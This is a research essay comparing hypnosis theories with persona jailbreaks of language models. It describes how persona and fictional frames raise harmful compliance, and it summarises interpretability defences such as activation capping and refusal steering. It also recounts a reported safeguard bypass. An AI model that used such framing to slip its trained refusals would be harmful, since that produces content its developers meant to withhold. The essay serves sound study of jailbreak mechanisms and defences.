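# What theories of hypnotic suggestion reveal about persona-based jailbreaks of language models

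## Hypnotic suggestion, trained refusals and the question that links them

Hypnosis is a procedure in which one person invites another to experience imagined events as if they were happening by themselves. Some people respond strongly. When the hypnotist says that their arm is getting light, they feel it float up without lifting it. A persona jailbreak has a language model speak as a character or continue a story so that it answers a request it would normally decline. The two are alike on the surface because in both, words alone quickly change behaviour that had seemed settled.

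Psychologists have argued for more than a century about why people respond to hypnosis, and have developed detailed theories, control conditions and measuring scales. It is harder to determine whether any of this work explains what a persona does to a trained model than whether hypnosis and persona prompting look alike. Some security papers describe attacks on models with the word "hypnotise" but don't use any theory of hypnosis.

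### A session, step by step

Gélébart, Fouré and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding hypnotic consciousness*, ran hypnosis sessions while recording brain waves, heart rate and muscle activity. The volunteer sat in an armchair, held out the left arm and stared at the thumb until the arm sank and the eyes closed. The hypnotist talked about breathing out and letting the muscles relax, then counted, inviting the volunteer to become more absorbed with each number. This opening, called the induction, marks what follows as hypnosis, and here it took only a few minutes.

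The hypnotist then gave suggestions, which are statements inviting a person to experience or do something as if it were happening by itself. The hypnotist suggested that the volunteer's arm was rising, then that it was turning as rigid as a bar of iron, and then told the volunteer to try to bend it. Each volunteer made ten attempts of about four seconds each. Three volunteers did bend the arm, and the researchers dropped them from the analysis. At the end, the hypnotist drew the volunteer's attention back to the room, checked that the fingers, hand and arm moved normally, and asked what the experience had been like.

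The people whose arms had trembled visibly reported trying to move an arm that felt constrained. Those whose arms had stayed still had not really tried, because bending felt impossible or they could not send the command to move. Both groups described a similar loss of the usual sense of controlling their own arm, and this report matters more than the stiff arm. Lush and Dienes (2019), in *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*, call the experience of involuntariness the central feature of all hypnotic responding. Someone who keeps an arm straight to be polite behaves the same way but has not responded hypnotically.

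Gélébart and colleagues included only people who had already responded to at least six of twelve test suggestions, including one much like this. Their study is good evidence of what a response feels like, but because participants were selected this way, it can't show how common a response is.

### A special state, or ordinary psychology

Researchers have long disputed whether hypnotic induction puts people into a special state of mind. *Hypnotic induction is followed by state-like changes* (Jamieson and Burgess, 2014) traces the dispute to 1784, when a royal commission under Benjamin Franklin reported on the practices of the healer Franz Mesmer. A century later, the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot held that hypnosis was a pathological condition similar to hysteria, while Ambroise-Auguste Liébeault and Hippolyte Bernheim thought it was a normal mind's response to suggestion (Knafo and Weinberger,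 *Exploring the Role of Conscious and Unconscious Processes in Hypnosis*, 2024).

*The Existence of a Hypnotic State Revealed by Eye Movements* defines two modern positions. On the State View, there is a hypnotic state that differs in kind from ordinary waking. On the Non-State View, hypnosis involves only mental and neural states like those that occur outside it. The hypnosis division of the American Psychological Association leans towards the State View, at least in the wording of its definition. *Functional Changes in Brain Activity Using Hypnosis* quotes that definition, which begins "a state of consciousness involving focused attention".

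Both camps broadly agree that a change in how hypnotised people process information would settle the matter if unhypnotised people could not imitate it. Hypnosis has not yet passed this kind of test, whereas sleep does, since a technician can identify its stages from a brain-wave recording. *Is Hypnotic Induction Necessary to Experience Hypnosis* points out that nobody can define hypnosis independently of what people say about it. Jamieson and Burgess, who are sympathetic to the State View, concede that researchers would have found a distinctive pattern of brain-wave power long ago if it existed.

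Jamieson and Burgess looked at the timing relations between brain regions. They recorded brain activity in twelve highly suggestible students and eleven with low suggestibility, at rest, before the induction and again after it, but before any specific suggestion. If the induction creates a state, the recording should change after it, and only in the people who respond to hypnosis. On a measure that ignores signals reaching two electrodes from a single source, connectivity in the theta band (roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second) rose in the first group and not in the second. The more usual measure, which such shared signals inflate, showed no difference. With 23 participants, this is a hint of a state, and Jamieson and Burgess call it only a plausible indicator.

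According to Lush and Dienes, many researchers have since dropped the question as unproductive. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* calls the two-way split simplified and predicts that some combination of the views will prevail. Researchers still disagree about the process that produces hypnotic responses. Sociocognitive theories treat a hypnotic response as goal-directed social behaviour, shaped by what people expect hypnosis to be like. Dissociation theories propose a separation between mental processes that normally inform each other, such as acting and being aware of intending the act. Lush and Dienes also report that the best predictor of how people respond to suggestions after an induction is how they respond without one, which is awkward for anyone who puts great weight on the induction.

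### From base model to an assistant that refuses

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict how a text continues. The result, a base model, will continue a recipe as readily as an argument between two people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) stress that to continue a story well, the model has to represent what each character believes and wants. It therefore ends up able to write in the voices of many characters, or personas.

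A base model works as a rough assistant when someone gives it a transcript of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and has it write the Assistant's next line. Developers then use post-training to adjust the model's parameters, making helpful answers more likely and harmful ones less likely. They may train the model to imitate curated conversations, reward it for answers that people prefer, and train it to follow a written specification. One result is refusal, the trained response of declining a request judged harmful. Another is the Assistant persona, the helpful and harmless character that the model plays by default.

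Marks and colleagues favour the view that post-training refines one character and leaves the rest of the model's repertoire in place, though they say they are unsure how complete this account is. If it is even roughly right, the model still has other characters that a persona frame could evoke.

A harmless guessing game can stand in for dangerous requests. A model hosts the game, and its instructions contain a password and an order never to reveal it. The model declines when a player asks for the password, but reveals it when the player makes the same request in a different setting. The game is a simplification because its rule comes from an instruction at the top of the conversation, whereas a real refusal comes from training and ought to be harder to overcome.

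### Frames, and what counts as a jailbreak

The setting can change in two main ways. A persona frame assigns the model a character to speak as, such as another inhabitant of the game's castle. A fictional frame places the request inside a story, game or other imagined scenario, so that the password becomes a line in the story. Actual attempts usually combine the two. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) defines a roleplay wrapper as a template that surrounds a request with a persona, a scenario and response instructions. An effect of the whole wrapper therefore does not show that the persona caused it. The study also pairs each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form, which helps to separate the wrapper's effect on the model from the effect of the harmful content.

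A persona jailbreak occurs when such a frame obtains an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. A model can avoid refusing and still reveal nothing, for example by enthusiastically playing the castle's inhabitant, chatting about the drawbridge and inventing a false password. Researchers therefore have to count harmful compliance, in which the answer supplies the harmful content requested, separately from the mere absence of a refusal.

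Frames also change refusals when nobody is attempting a jailbreak. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on models, including one in which the participant divides rewards between arbitrary groups. It found that either persona tested sharply reduced refusals to take part, compared with no persona. Both personas included personality traits, so the experiment doesn't show whether the traits mattered or whether any assigned role, even just a name, would have had the same effect.

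A reported jailbreak can now lead a government to restrict a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, but objected that the evidence concerned only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. By 1 July the government had lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 was widely available again, while Mythos 5 was open only to approved US organisations, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The bypass concerned finding software vulnerabilities, and neither outlet links it to a persona.

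### Sarbin's four observations

The social psychologist Theodore Sarbin thought that hypnosis was a form of role-taking. In *Contributions to Role-Taking Theory* (1950), before arguing for this view, he listed four observations that any theory of hypnosis must explain: apparent discontinuity, apparent automaticity, a large response to mere words, and individual differences. Each has a counterpart in persona jailbreaks, though some match much more closely than others.

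Behaviour under hypnosis seems disconnected from what came before it. People stop reporting pain, or forget things they knew a moment ago. Similarly, a language model may withhold the password on one turn and reveal it on the next. With real harmful requests, the jump in compliance can be very large. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) put harmful questions to three open-weight models. Between 0.5 and 4.5% of responses were harmful when the question was asked alone, compared with 65.3 to 88.5% when a persona frame was added. The models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) are well behind the current frontier, so the size of the jump may differ in newer systems.

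Sarbin called the discontinuity "apparent" because, he argued, hypnosis mostly changes things people can do voluntarily and barely affects blood pressure or the pupils. The discontinuity in models may also be partly apparent, since another experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests a change that is more gradual than sudden. They assigned the model a role, asked it an unrelated question, and asked the harmful question on the next turn. The further the model's internal activity during the first answer was from its usual Assistant pattern, the more often the second answer was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

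The design happens to resemble Jamieson and Burgess's, since both take a measurement after the opening procedure and before the request that matters. Defenders of the State View could cite the result as support. But distance from the Assistant cannot fully explain harmful answers, because a model playing a demon gives more of them than a model playing an angel, though both are about equally far from the Assistant.

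Automaticity fits language models less well. Sarbin's hypnotised subjects seem to act without will, and afterwards they distinguish what they did from ordinary obedience because they had no experience of intending it. They also add details that nobody suggested. A model in character does this too, and may well invent a reason why the castle's inhabitant knows the password. *Automatic Minds* (Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani, 2025), a review that reports no new experiment, goes further and lists automaticity as the first of three deep parallels between hypnosis and language models, alongside weak self-monitoring and dependence on context. But if a model's output is automatic because each word comes from a single pass through the network, then its refusals are automatic in the same sense, and automaticity cannot explain why a frame turns a refusal into an answer. The human case was puzzling because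 of what subjects reported about their experience, and nobody knows how to interpret such a report from a model.

Hypnosis also shows a mismatch between cause and effect. The hypnotist "merely talks to the subject", as Sarbin put it, yet the changes are like those one might expect from fever, exhaustion or drugs. Wording can also strongly affect models. *DeflectBench* (2026), a benchmark of requests to write fallacious arguments, compared seven ways of framing them. Two of the four models refused about a third of the direct requests, and one framing brought refusals close to zero in all four. The claim being argued for made little difference. Under that framing, however, between 89 and 99% of the complying answers labelled the fallacy as a fallacy, so the models were not simply providing what they had refused to write before. Other framings made two of the models refuse.

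The puzzle is also different for models. The question is why a few sentences of framing can outweigh the explicit order to keep the password or, in the serious cases, long training. It is no surprise that text can influence a chat model in the password game, because the model has only text to respond to, whereas a person's response to words also depends on their eyes, muscles and lifelong habits.

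Sarbin complained that theorists had neglected the most obvious observation, that people differ. Many do not respond to an induction, some respond mildly, and a few show every classical effect. Since the details of the procedure seemed to matter little, he concluded that the explanation must lie in the person. Models differ too, and two of the four in *DeflectBench* refused no direct requests. But with models the details of the procedure matter enormously, as the angel and the demon show, so a ranking of models by how readily they give up the password might change with a different story. Whether models have anything like a stable level of suggestibility is an open question.

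### Three strengths of analogy

When somebody says that a persona jailbreak is like hypnosis, the claim can have any of three strengths, and they need different evidence.

The weakest is that the same description fits both cases: words alone produce a marked change in behaviour, and the change varies from one individual to another. This is largely true, but it settles very little, because one description can cover different causes. In the study by Gélébart and colleagues, for example, tremblers and non-tremblers ended up with equally straight arms and similar reports of lost control, but they reached that result in different ways. The same volunteers also kept their arms straight when they were fully awake and the researchers asked them to pretend.

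A stronger claim is that the same predictions hold for people and models. To test it, a theory of hypnosis has to predict something about models that could turn out to be false. For example, the people who respond to suggestions without an induction are also the ones who respond after one. If a frame corresponds to the induction and the request to the suggestion, then models that give up the password more readily when asked plainly should also give it up more readily in character. This could easily be false, because frames might work best on the models that refuse most firmly. Lu and colleagues tested only three models, which is too few to decide. If the prediction held, the theory would be useful to people who test models, even if brains and networks produced the result in different ways.

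The strongest claim is that the same mechanism operates in hypnotised people and language models. This would mean that they share a functional organisation, though not neurons, and that the same change in how its parts relate produces the response in both. Those parts might be, for instance, one that monitors and one that acts. Evidence for the claim has to come from intervention as well as resemblance. Changing the supposed cause in the person and in the model should change the response in the way the shared account requires. Researchers can already do this to a model fairly directly. Lu and colleagues shifted models' internal activity towards the Assistant persona and got fewer harmful answers, mostly because the models gave harmless answers rather than refusing.

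How hypnosis works in people is much less certain. Riva and colleagues argue that it impairs a supervisory system in the brain while leaving routine, automatic control intact, and that language models consist of the automatic part alone. But Lush and Dienes report that theories in which hypnosis weakens executive control conflict with a large body of evidence that top-down control continues during hypnotic responding. A model could therefore match Riva and colleagues' account and still not work the way a hypnotised person does.

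## Role-taking: the hypnotised subject and the model as players of a part

Sarbin explained his four observations by proposing that hypnotised people are playing the part of a hypnotised person, much as an actor plays Hamlet. He called this role-taking, by which he meant behaving and perceiving in line with one's conception of a part, with more or less of the self involved. On this view, hypnosis requires the right motivation, knowledge of how the part goes and an aptitude for playing parts, but no special physiology. Anyone who lacks one of these three will not respond.

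Role-taking theory seems the easiest theory of hypnosis to apply to a language model, because a persona frame explicitly gives the model a part to play.

### What the part requires

Sarbin used "favourable motivation" to mean both wanting to be hypnotised and having a self-image that does not clash with one's picture of the part. His example is a 21-year-old student who went rigid, hallucinated and forgot things on cue at a classroom demonstration. Her father then told her not to submit to such indignities. When Sarbin tried to hypnotise her in his laboratory a week after the demonstration, she fought to keep her eyes open, and he gave up after half an hour. She still knew the part and had already shown that she could play it, so Sarbin concluded that it no longer fitted how she saw herself. Broader evidence linking motives to suggestibility was thin. The psychologist Robert White had found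 a correlation of 0.42 between suggestibility and a need for deference, but most earlier attempts to find such a link had failed.

Role perception is a person's idea of what hypnotised people do, picked up from films, novels, rumours and folk tales. Sarbin asked a class to describe hypnosis in writing, and a week later tried to hypnotise twelve volunteers from it. Six responded well, and four of them did things unprompted that matched their essays. One, who had written that a trance requires closed eyes, woke up whenever a task required her to open hers. Another, who had written that most people can't be hypnotised the first time, failed completely at the first attempt and passed every test at the second. However, Sarbin seems to have gone back to the essays after seeing the behaviour, which makes matches easier to find.

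He also tried a standard induction on ten hospital patients without using the word "hypnosis". None responded, and five fell asleep. When he explained what hypnosis was and repeated the induction using the word, three responded. He took this to show that people need to know the part before they can play it, though the explanation also gave the patients something to expect.

To look for the aptitude, Sarbin tested 70 undergraduates and excluded the 36 who did not respond, hoping to remove the unmotivated. He then compared 16 deep responders with 18 light ones on a questionnaire scale that identifies patients with hysteria. Twelve of the deep responders and four of the light ones scored above the cut-off. None was known to have hysteria, so he suggested that hysterical patients and good hypnotic subjects share a talent for role-taking, which probably depends on vivid imagination.

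The weakness of Sarbin's theory is that it can explain almost any result. If volunteers knew the part but didn't respond, he could blame their motivation or their aptitude, and he had no independent way to tell which was responsible. The theory can be tested better on models, because researchers can measure how a model plays harmless characters before looking at what it does with harmful requests.

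### Acting, absorption and the charge of pretence

Comparing hypnosis to theatre makes it much less mysterious. The hypnotist is like a director and the subject like an actor, and it isn't surprising when an actor's voice, posture and breathing change at a director's request. Some actors also report becoming so absorbed in a role that they hardly notice the audience. Sarbin thought their accounts were often hard to tell apart from those of hypnotised people.

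One objection to role-taking theories of hypnosis is that actors know they are acting. The psychologist P. C. Young had complained that such theories reduce hypnosis to a game that subjects play with themselves and the experimenter. Sarbin replied with a scale of how far the self merges with the part. Deliberate pretence occupies only one end, that of technical acting, where the performer keeps the two separate. Next come "heated" acting, hypnosis, the hysterias, and finally ecstasy and mystical experience, in which self and part are no longer distinct. The stages overlap, so an absorbed actor may be further along than a lightly hypnotised volunteer.

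He had some evidence that hypnotised people were not only pretending. In a study with J. H. Lewis, he told hypnotised people with hunger contractions to imagine eating a meal. The deeper their hypnosis, the better they suppressed the contractions, which few people could fake to please the experimenter. People who could not be hypnotised showed no such effect.

Outward behaviour is a much poorer guide to where someone is on the scale. Orne (1962), in *Implications for psychotherapy derived from current research on the nature of hypnosis*, describes recruiting people who had repeatedly failed to enter hypnosis and telling them to fake it. The hypnotist knew that some subjects were faking but not which ones. The simulators were often impossible to tell from hypnotised subjects, even when someone pinched them or gave them electric shocks, but they lacked the altered experience. Sarbin's answer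 to Young therefore depends on what people report about their experience. With a model, researchers have to look for the difference in its internal activity instead.

### Orne's false sign

The best evidence that people learn the part comes from an experiment in *The Nature of Hypnosis*, for which the psychiatrist Martin Orne invented a symptom that sounded plausible but that nobody had ever shown spontaneously under hypnosis. He chose catalepsy, a stiffness in which a limb stays where someone puts it, but only in the dominant hand. Hypnotised people often show catalepsy, but not in that hand alone.

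Two sections of a psychology course at Boston University heard nearly identical lectures, with the same three people demonstrating hypnosis. The demonstrators' dominant hands went stiff in only one of the lectures. About a month later, volunteers from both sections were hypnotised in mixed groups. The experimenter did not know who had heard which lecture, and he learned who was left-handed only after recording any stiffness.

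Five of the nine volunteers who had seen the false sign showed it, compared with none of the nine who had not. One of the five was left-handed and stiffened the left hand, so at least this volunteer had learned a rule about the dominant hand and had not just copied a stiff right arm. Two others in the taught group stiffened both hands, as did three in the comparison group, and Orne thought that repeated testing had given those three the idea. The groups are tiny, but chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 3% of the time.

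This is good evidence for role perception, but it doesn't establish that people respond to hypnosis because they are playing a part. Orne treated the learned behaviour as "artifact" and wanted to know whether an "essence" would remain after he had accounted for it. Two of the volunteers who saw the false sign went into hypnosis without showing any stiffness, so knowing about a sign did not guarantee that a volunteer would show it. People evidently learn a script for hypnosis, but something else may enable them to follow it while feeling that their arm is moving by itself.

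### The Assistant as a part

Each of Sarbin's three conditions has a counterpart in language models. Motivation corresponds to instruction-following, because post-training rewards a model for following prompts, and a persona frame is an instruction to play a character. Role perception corresponds to the knowledge of characters that a model acquires in pretraining from novels, scripts, interviews and forum arguments. Aptitude corresponds to skill at keeping a character consistent. If the theory carries over, a persona frame should fail on a model that lacks any of the three, and the model's behaviour in character should depend on what that character is known for.

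Sarbin's student resisted because the part clashed with her picture of herself. This translation leaves that out, because following an instruction involves no such picture. Does a model have anything that a part could clash with?

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compared a chat system to an improvising performer, because the model doesn't settle on one fully worked-out character in advance. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model just gives answers that fit the earlier ones. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, the model maintains a range of characters consistent with the conversation so far, and each new line narrows or shifts that range. A user can therefore steer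 it into a part that its designers never intended.

According to Shanahan and colleagues, a language model has no true nature for a jailbreak to expose, because it is "role-play all the way down". If they are right, a model has no self for a part to merge with, so Sarbin's scale has nothing to measure in it.

But they were writing about base models, before post-training. Marks and colleagues, who credit the general idea to earlier work, including that of Shanahan and colleagues, apply it to finished assistants. The Assistant persona, which post-training refines, could serve as the self in Sarbin's theory without being a self in any deeper sense, because a new part can fit or clash with it. Marks and colleagues leave open whether something with aims of its own lies behind the Assistant. Sarbin's theory can apply either way, as long as the default character is stable enough to interfere with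 other parts.

They also describe what amounts to Orne's experiment on a model. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but included no examples of Pangolin doing so. When the researchers told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Like Orne's subjects, the model acted on a made-up fact about a part once it was assigned that part. The experiment shows that a model can learn what a character does, but, like Orne's, it doesn't explain why a character can displace a refusal.

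### Finding the part inside a model

A persona frame visibly changes a model's answers. To study what it does inside the model, Lu and colleagues needed a way to represent a role as a set of numbers.

They listed 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive, and wrote five instructions for playing each. The model answered 240 questions under each instruction, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. A second model judged whether the first had fully played the role in each answer, played it while still identifying as an AI, or not played it at all. For the answers in which the first model did play the role, the researchers averaged the activations, which are the numbers passing through a middle layer of the network. This average, called a role vector, summarises the network's activity when it plays a particular role, such as a jester.

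The researchers then looked for the direction along which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The model's ordinary answers lay almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis by taking the average activations for ordinary Assistant answers and subtracting the average for all the fully played roles. The position of an answer's activations along this axis shows how much the model is operating as the Assistant.

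Much of this structure seems to predate post-training. When the researchers ran the same answers through the base version of Gemma, the main directions of variation were nearly identical. They also tried steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a chosen direction in its internal activations. When they steered base models towards the Assistant, the models completed sentences about their purpose in the voices of therapists and consultants. So the Assistant, like the hypnotic subject's part, draws on characters that already existed. *Many Are My Names* (2026) has since used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, to look for the Assistant and its alternatives in finer detail.

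### How fully a model takes the part

The role-susceptibility test comes close to measuring a model's position on Sarbin's scale. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles that resemble the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, because models normally play these while still identifying as an AI. They assigned models each role and asked questions like "What is your name?" When assigned the role of a debugger, Qwen gave its product name and maker. When the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

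All three models took on new identities more often under this kind of steering. Llama did so most readily and was as likely to become a human as a machine with an invented name. Gemma usually took non-human identities, while Qwen tended to make up a human past. At extreme settings, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, theatrical prose.

The milder settings offer the more useful parallel with Sarbin's scale, which runs from technical acting to ecstasy. The instruction and the model's knowledge of debuggers stayed the same, but the model went from playing an AI doing a debugger's job to playing a person with a debugger's life. The experimenters could adjust how far the model merged with its part, which Sarbin could only infer in his subjects. The resemblance at the mystical end is probably a coincidence, because bards, prophets and ghosts cluster at the far end of the axis, and a strong push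 in that direction should produce something like their voices.

Several results suggest that this matters for harmful answers. Without steering, persona frames obtained harmful answers most of the time. When Lu and colleagues steered the models towards the Assistant, the frames became less effective. Steering away from it made them only slightly more effective, perhaps because their success rate was already high. The frames came from an existing set covering 44 categories of harm, whose creators had chosen characters likely to comply. The high rates therefore show that models follow persona frames of this sort, but not how models would respond when given an arbitrary character, or how much the scenario and instructions around the character contribute.

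The experiment that asked a harmful question one turn after a harmless one covers a wider range of characters, with 440 harmful questions after each of 2,750 opening exchanges. Distance from the Assistant correlated with later harmful answers, but accounted for only about 15 to 27% of the variation. Openings near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Further out, much depended on the role, as the difference between the angel and the demon shows.

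Role-taking theory can explain that contrast through role perception. The model's training text includes stories about angels and demons, and the model plays each character as the stories describe it. Moving away from the Assistant persona makes harmful answers possible, and the new character's reputation affects whether the model gives them.

### A part that each new line can change

Hypnotists usually talk as if their subjects go deeper step by step. If a persona worked like that, a model's position on the axis should depend heavily on its previous position. Lu and colleagues tested something close to this in long simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They turned 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict where on the axis the model's next answer would fall.

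The latest message alone accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. This is what one would expect if each message largely sets the position afresh. The size of the move then depends just as much on where the previous message had left the model, and the latest message carries little information about that. The evidence is weakened somewhat because people choose each message in light of the conversation so far, so the latest message also reflects some of the history.

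In one conversation, the opening message assigned Qwen the part of an information broker involved in insider trading, and the model answered several unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations and practical advice, and the model's activity returned to the Assistant's range, although nobody had told it to stop playing the broker. It refused the next harmful request in about half of the repeated runs, whereas it had answered such requests consistently before. This fits Shanahan and colleagues' improviser, who works from the latest line, much better than it fits a subject sinking into a trance.

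Even so, hypnosis may depend more on the hypnotist's behaviour than the talk of depth suggests. Orne describes a hypnotist who became convinced that a highly responsive subject was only simulating hypnosis. The hypnotist gave the usual suggestions but no longer played his own part convincingly, and the subject failed to go into a deep trance and became hostile. This is a single case, but it suggests that a hypnotised subject's role, too, can break down when the hypnotist stops supporting it.

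### Holding the model near the Assistant

If leaving the Assistant helps to cause harmful answers, preventing the model from leaving should reduce them. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which corrects the activations only when they stray too far:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations at one layer, and v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of one. ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activations extend along the axis, and τ is the lowest value allowed. Suppose τ is 10. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 12, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 4, the smaller of −6 and 0 is −6, so the formula adds 6v to the activations, which raises ⟨h, v⟩ to 10. The formula changes the activations only along the axis.

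The best setting put τ close to the Assistant's average and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The starting rates were so high that more than a quarter of the answers were still harmful.

When capped, Qwen still played the broker, but it pointed the user to ethical alternatives or declined. A model can evidently play a part and still give harmless answers, as long as enough of the Assistant persona remains. In Sarbin's terms, capping kept the model's acting towards the technical end.

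The cap's effect could also be explained without role-taking. The axis is the difference between the Assistant and everything else, so it includes whatever makes the Assistant harmless along with the rest of its persona. The cap may have worked by keeping the model cautious, and its effect on the part the model plays may have been incidental. To choose between these explanations, researchers need to vary the persona and the refusal separately.

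### Taking the persona away

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) identified a refusal direction and a persona direction in the activations of several small open-weight models. They calculated the refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. The persona direction is the change in activations when a roleplay wrapper is added to a harmful prompt. They could then suppress the persona direction, amplify the refusal direction, or do both while the model answered.

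The percentages below are the share of answers that an automated judge rated as harmful. Mistral, like most language models, uses an attention mechanism, while Falcon-Mamba instead carries information forward through a running memory. The two models faced different persona jailbreaks, so their columns are not directly comparable.

| What Bosco and Srinivasan changed | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
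| Nothing | 81.5% | 97% |
| Suppressed the persona direction | 79.5% | 96% |
| Amplified the refusal direction | 38.0% | 77% |
| Did both | 17.5% | 5% |

Removing the part did little to restore the model's usual refusals. This is a serious problem for the simplest role-taking account, in which the model complies only because it is answering as the character and should refuse again once the character is removed.

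Amplifying refusal worked better. With Falcon-Mamba, it raised the number of answers that opened with a disclaimer from 13 to 169 out of 200, but 28 of those visibly went on to comply. Bosco and Srinivasan think that the character, still in the prompt, regains its influence as the model goes on writing. That would explain why suppressing the persona helps only once something else has started a refusal. The frame appears both to weaken the refusal and to supply a character that keeps the answer going, and undoing either effect leaves the other in place.

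This evidence also has weaknesses. The persona direction comes from the whole wrapper, not from the character alone, and it may miss much of what makes the character effective. The combined treatment failed on two models with other architectures, and with a different roleplay jailbreak it only lowered Mistral's rate from 86 to 51%. Still, the persona direction must capture something relevant, because adding its suppression lowered the rate from 77 to 5%.

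The numbers can't be compared directly with those for steering towards the Assistant, which succeeded, because the models and jailbreaks differ, but so do the interventions. Suppressing a persona removes one character without determining which one replaces it, while steering towards the Assistant restores a particular character, along with its harmless habits. An actor who stops playing Hamlet normally returns to ordinary life, but a model that stops playing the broker may need help to return to being the Assistant.

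### Villains, and whether the part must fit

Sarbin wrote that when an actor's self and part clash, the performance is unconvincing or does the actor terrible psychological harm. His claim about motivation therefore implies that a model whose default character is honest and harmless should be bad at playing villains, even outside jailbreaks.

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 18 model configurations on 800 fictional characters, with 200 at each of four moral levels. The levels ranged from paragons, such as Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables*, to villains, such as the cruel boy king Joffrey Baratheon. Each model was given a character profile and a scene and continued the story. A judge model then deducted points whenever the character acted inconsistently with the profile. Average scores fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for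 egoists and 2.62 for villains.

The models' performance drops most when they play egoists, who are not yet outright malicious. Among the villains, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness lowered the models' scores most. In one scene, two scheming rulers are supposed to probe each other for weakness, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them shouting insults and shoving. Yi and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses the behaviour these parts require, which is nearly the same as Sarbin's claim about congruence.

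Some of their own results fit that conclusion poorly. Models lost slightly more points on loyal paragons than on manipulative villains, though loyalty is hardly at odds with being a good assistant. They also did well with some brutal characters, such as Francis Begbie in *Trainspotting*. If the clash with harmlessness were the main problem, Begbie should have been as hard to play as a schemer. Honesty may be the trait that clashes most, or schemers may be hard to write because they say one thing and want another. A comparison with base models, which have had no safety training, would help to decide between these explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

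The wording of the instruction made almost no difference either, although telling a model that it is the character might be expected to draw it further into the part than telling it to play the character. Villains scored 2.61 with the first wording and 2.60 with the second. General ability did not predict success at playing villains. GLM-4.6 ranked first as a villain but tenth on a leaderboard for ordinary conversation, while Claude Opus 4.1 in its reasoning mode ranked fourteenth as a villain and joint first in conversation. This gives some support to the idea that role-taking is a separate aptitude.

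For persona jailbreaks, though, how well the model plays its part may not matter. Sarbin's student stopped responding once the part no longer suited her. A hypnotic response is the performance itself, so a subject who fails to play the part also fails to respond. A model, however, can play an unsuitable part badly and still supply what the user wants. In the password game, it might turn the castle's treacherous steward into a cartoon who cackles and threatens everyone, and then reveal the password. Yi and colleagues scored only the acting, so their results can't show whether a model that plays villains well is also easier to jailbreak.

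## Expectancy: responses that follow from being anticipated

When Sarbin explained hypnosis to his hospital patients, he gave them an expectation as well as a role. The psychologist Irving Kirsch built a theory of hypnosis on such expectations. According to Kirsch, a hypnotized person's arm rises largely because the person expects it to.

"Expectation" can mean at least three things in a language model. The most obvious is text prediction, which models are trained to do. It makes Kirsch's theory seem well suited to them, but it is the meaning least related to the theory.

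### A particular kind of expectation

Kirsch (1999), in *Hypnosis and Placebos*, defines a response expectancy as the expectation of a nonvolitional response, one that happens without the person intending it. Examples of such responses are pain, alertness, sadness and an arm that seems to float up. An intention, by contrast, is the expectation of a voluntary act. Someone about to raise an arm expects it to go up only because they are going to raise it. Kirsch calls expectations of rewards such as money, food and praise stimulus expectancies, because the rewards come from outside the person.

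Expecting a response is also different from wanting it. People expect coffee to make them alert at any hour, but they drink it in the morning because they want that effect and avoid it in the evening because they don't. Most hypnotic subjects do want the suggestions to work, and they help them along by imagining things or directing their attention. Kirsch compares them to an actor who voluntarily thinks of sad experiences to bring on involuntary tears.

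Response expectancies tend to be self-confirming. People who expect to lie awake often do, whereas expecting to receive money doesn't make it happen. Kirsch also holds that people learn what to expect more from their own experience than from other people's. Together these claims imply a loop in which a volunteer expects an arm to feel light, feels it become a little lighter, and then finds the next suggestion easier to believe. This would explain why skilled hypnotists start with suggestions that are almost certain to succeed.

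Kirsch applies the same theory to placebos. In one experiment, he and a colleague put a fake local anaesthetic on one part of the body, then applied a painful stimulus to that part and an untreated part at the same time. People reported less pain in the treated part. A general feeling of calm or trust can't explain this, because it would have affected both parts.

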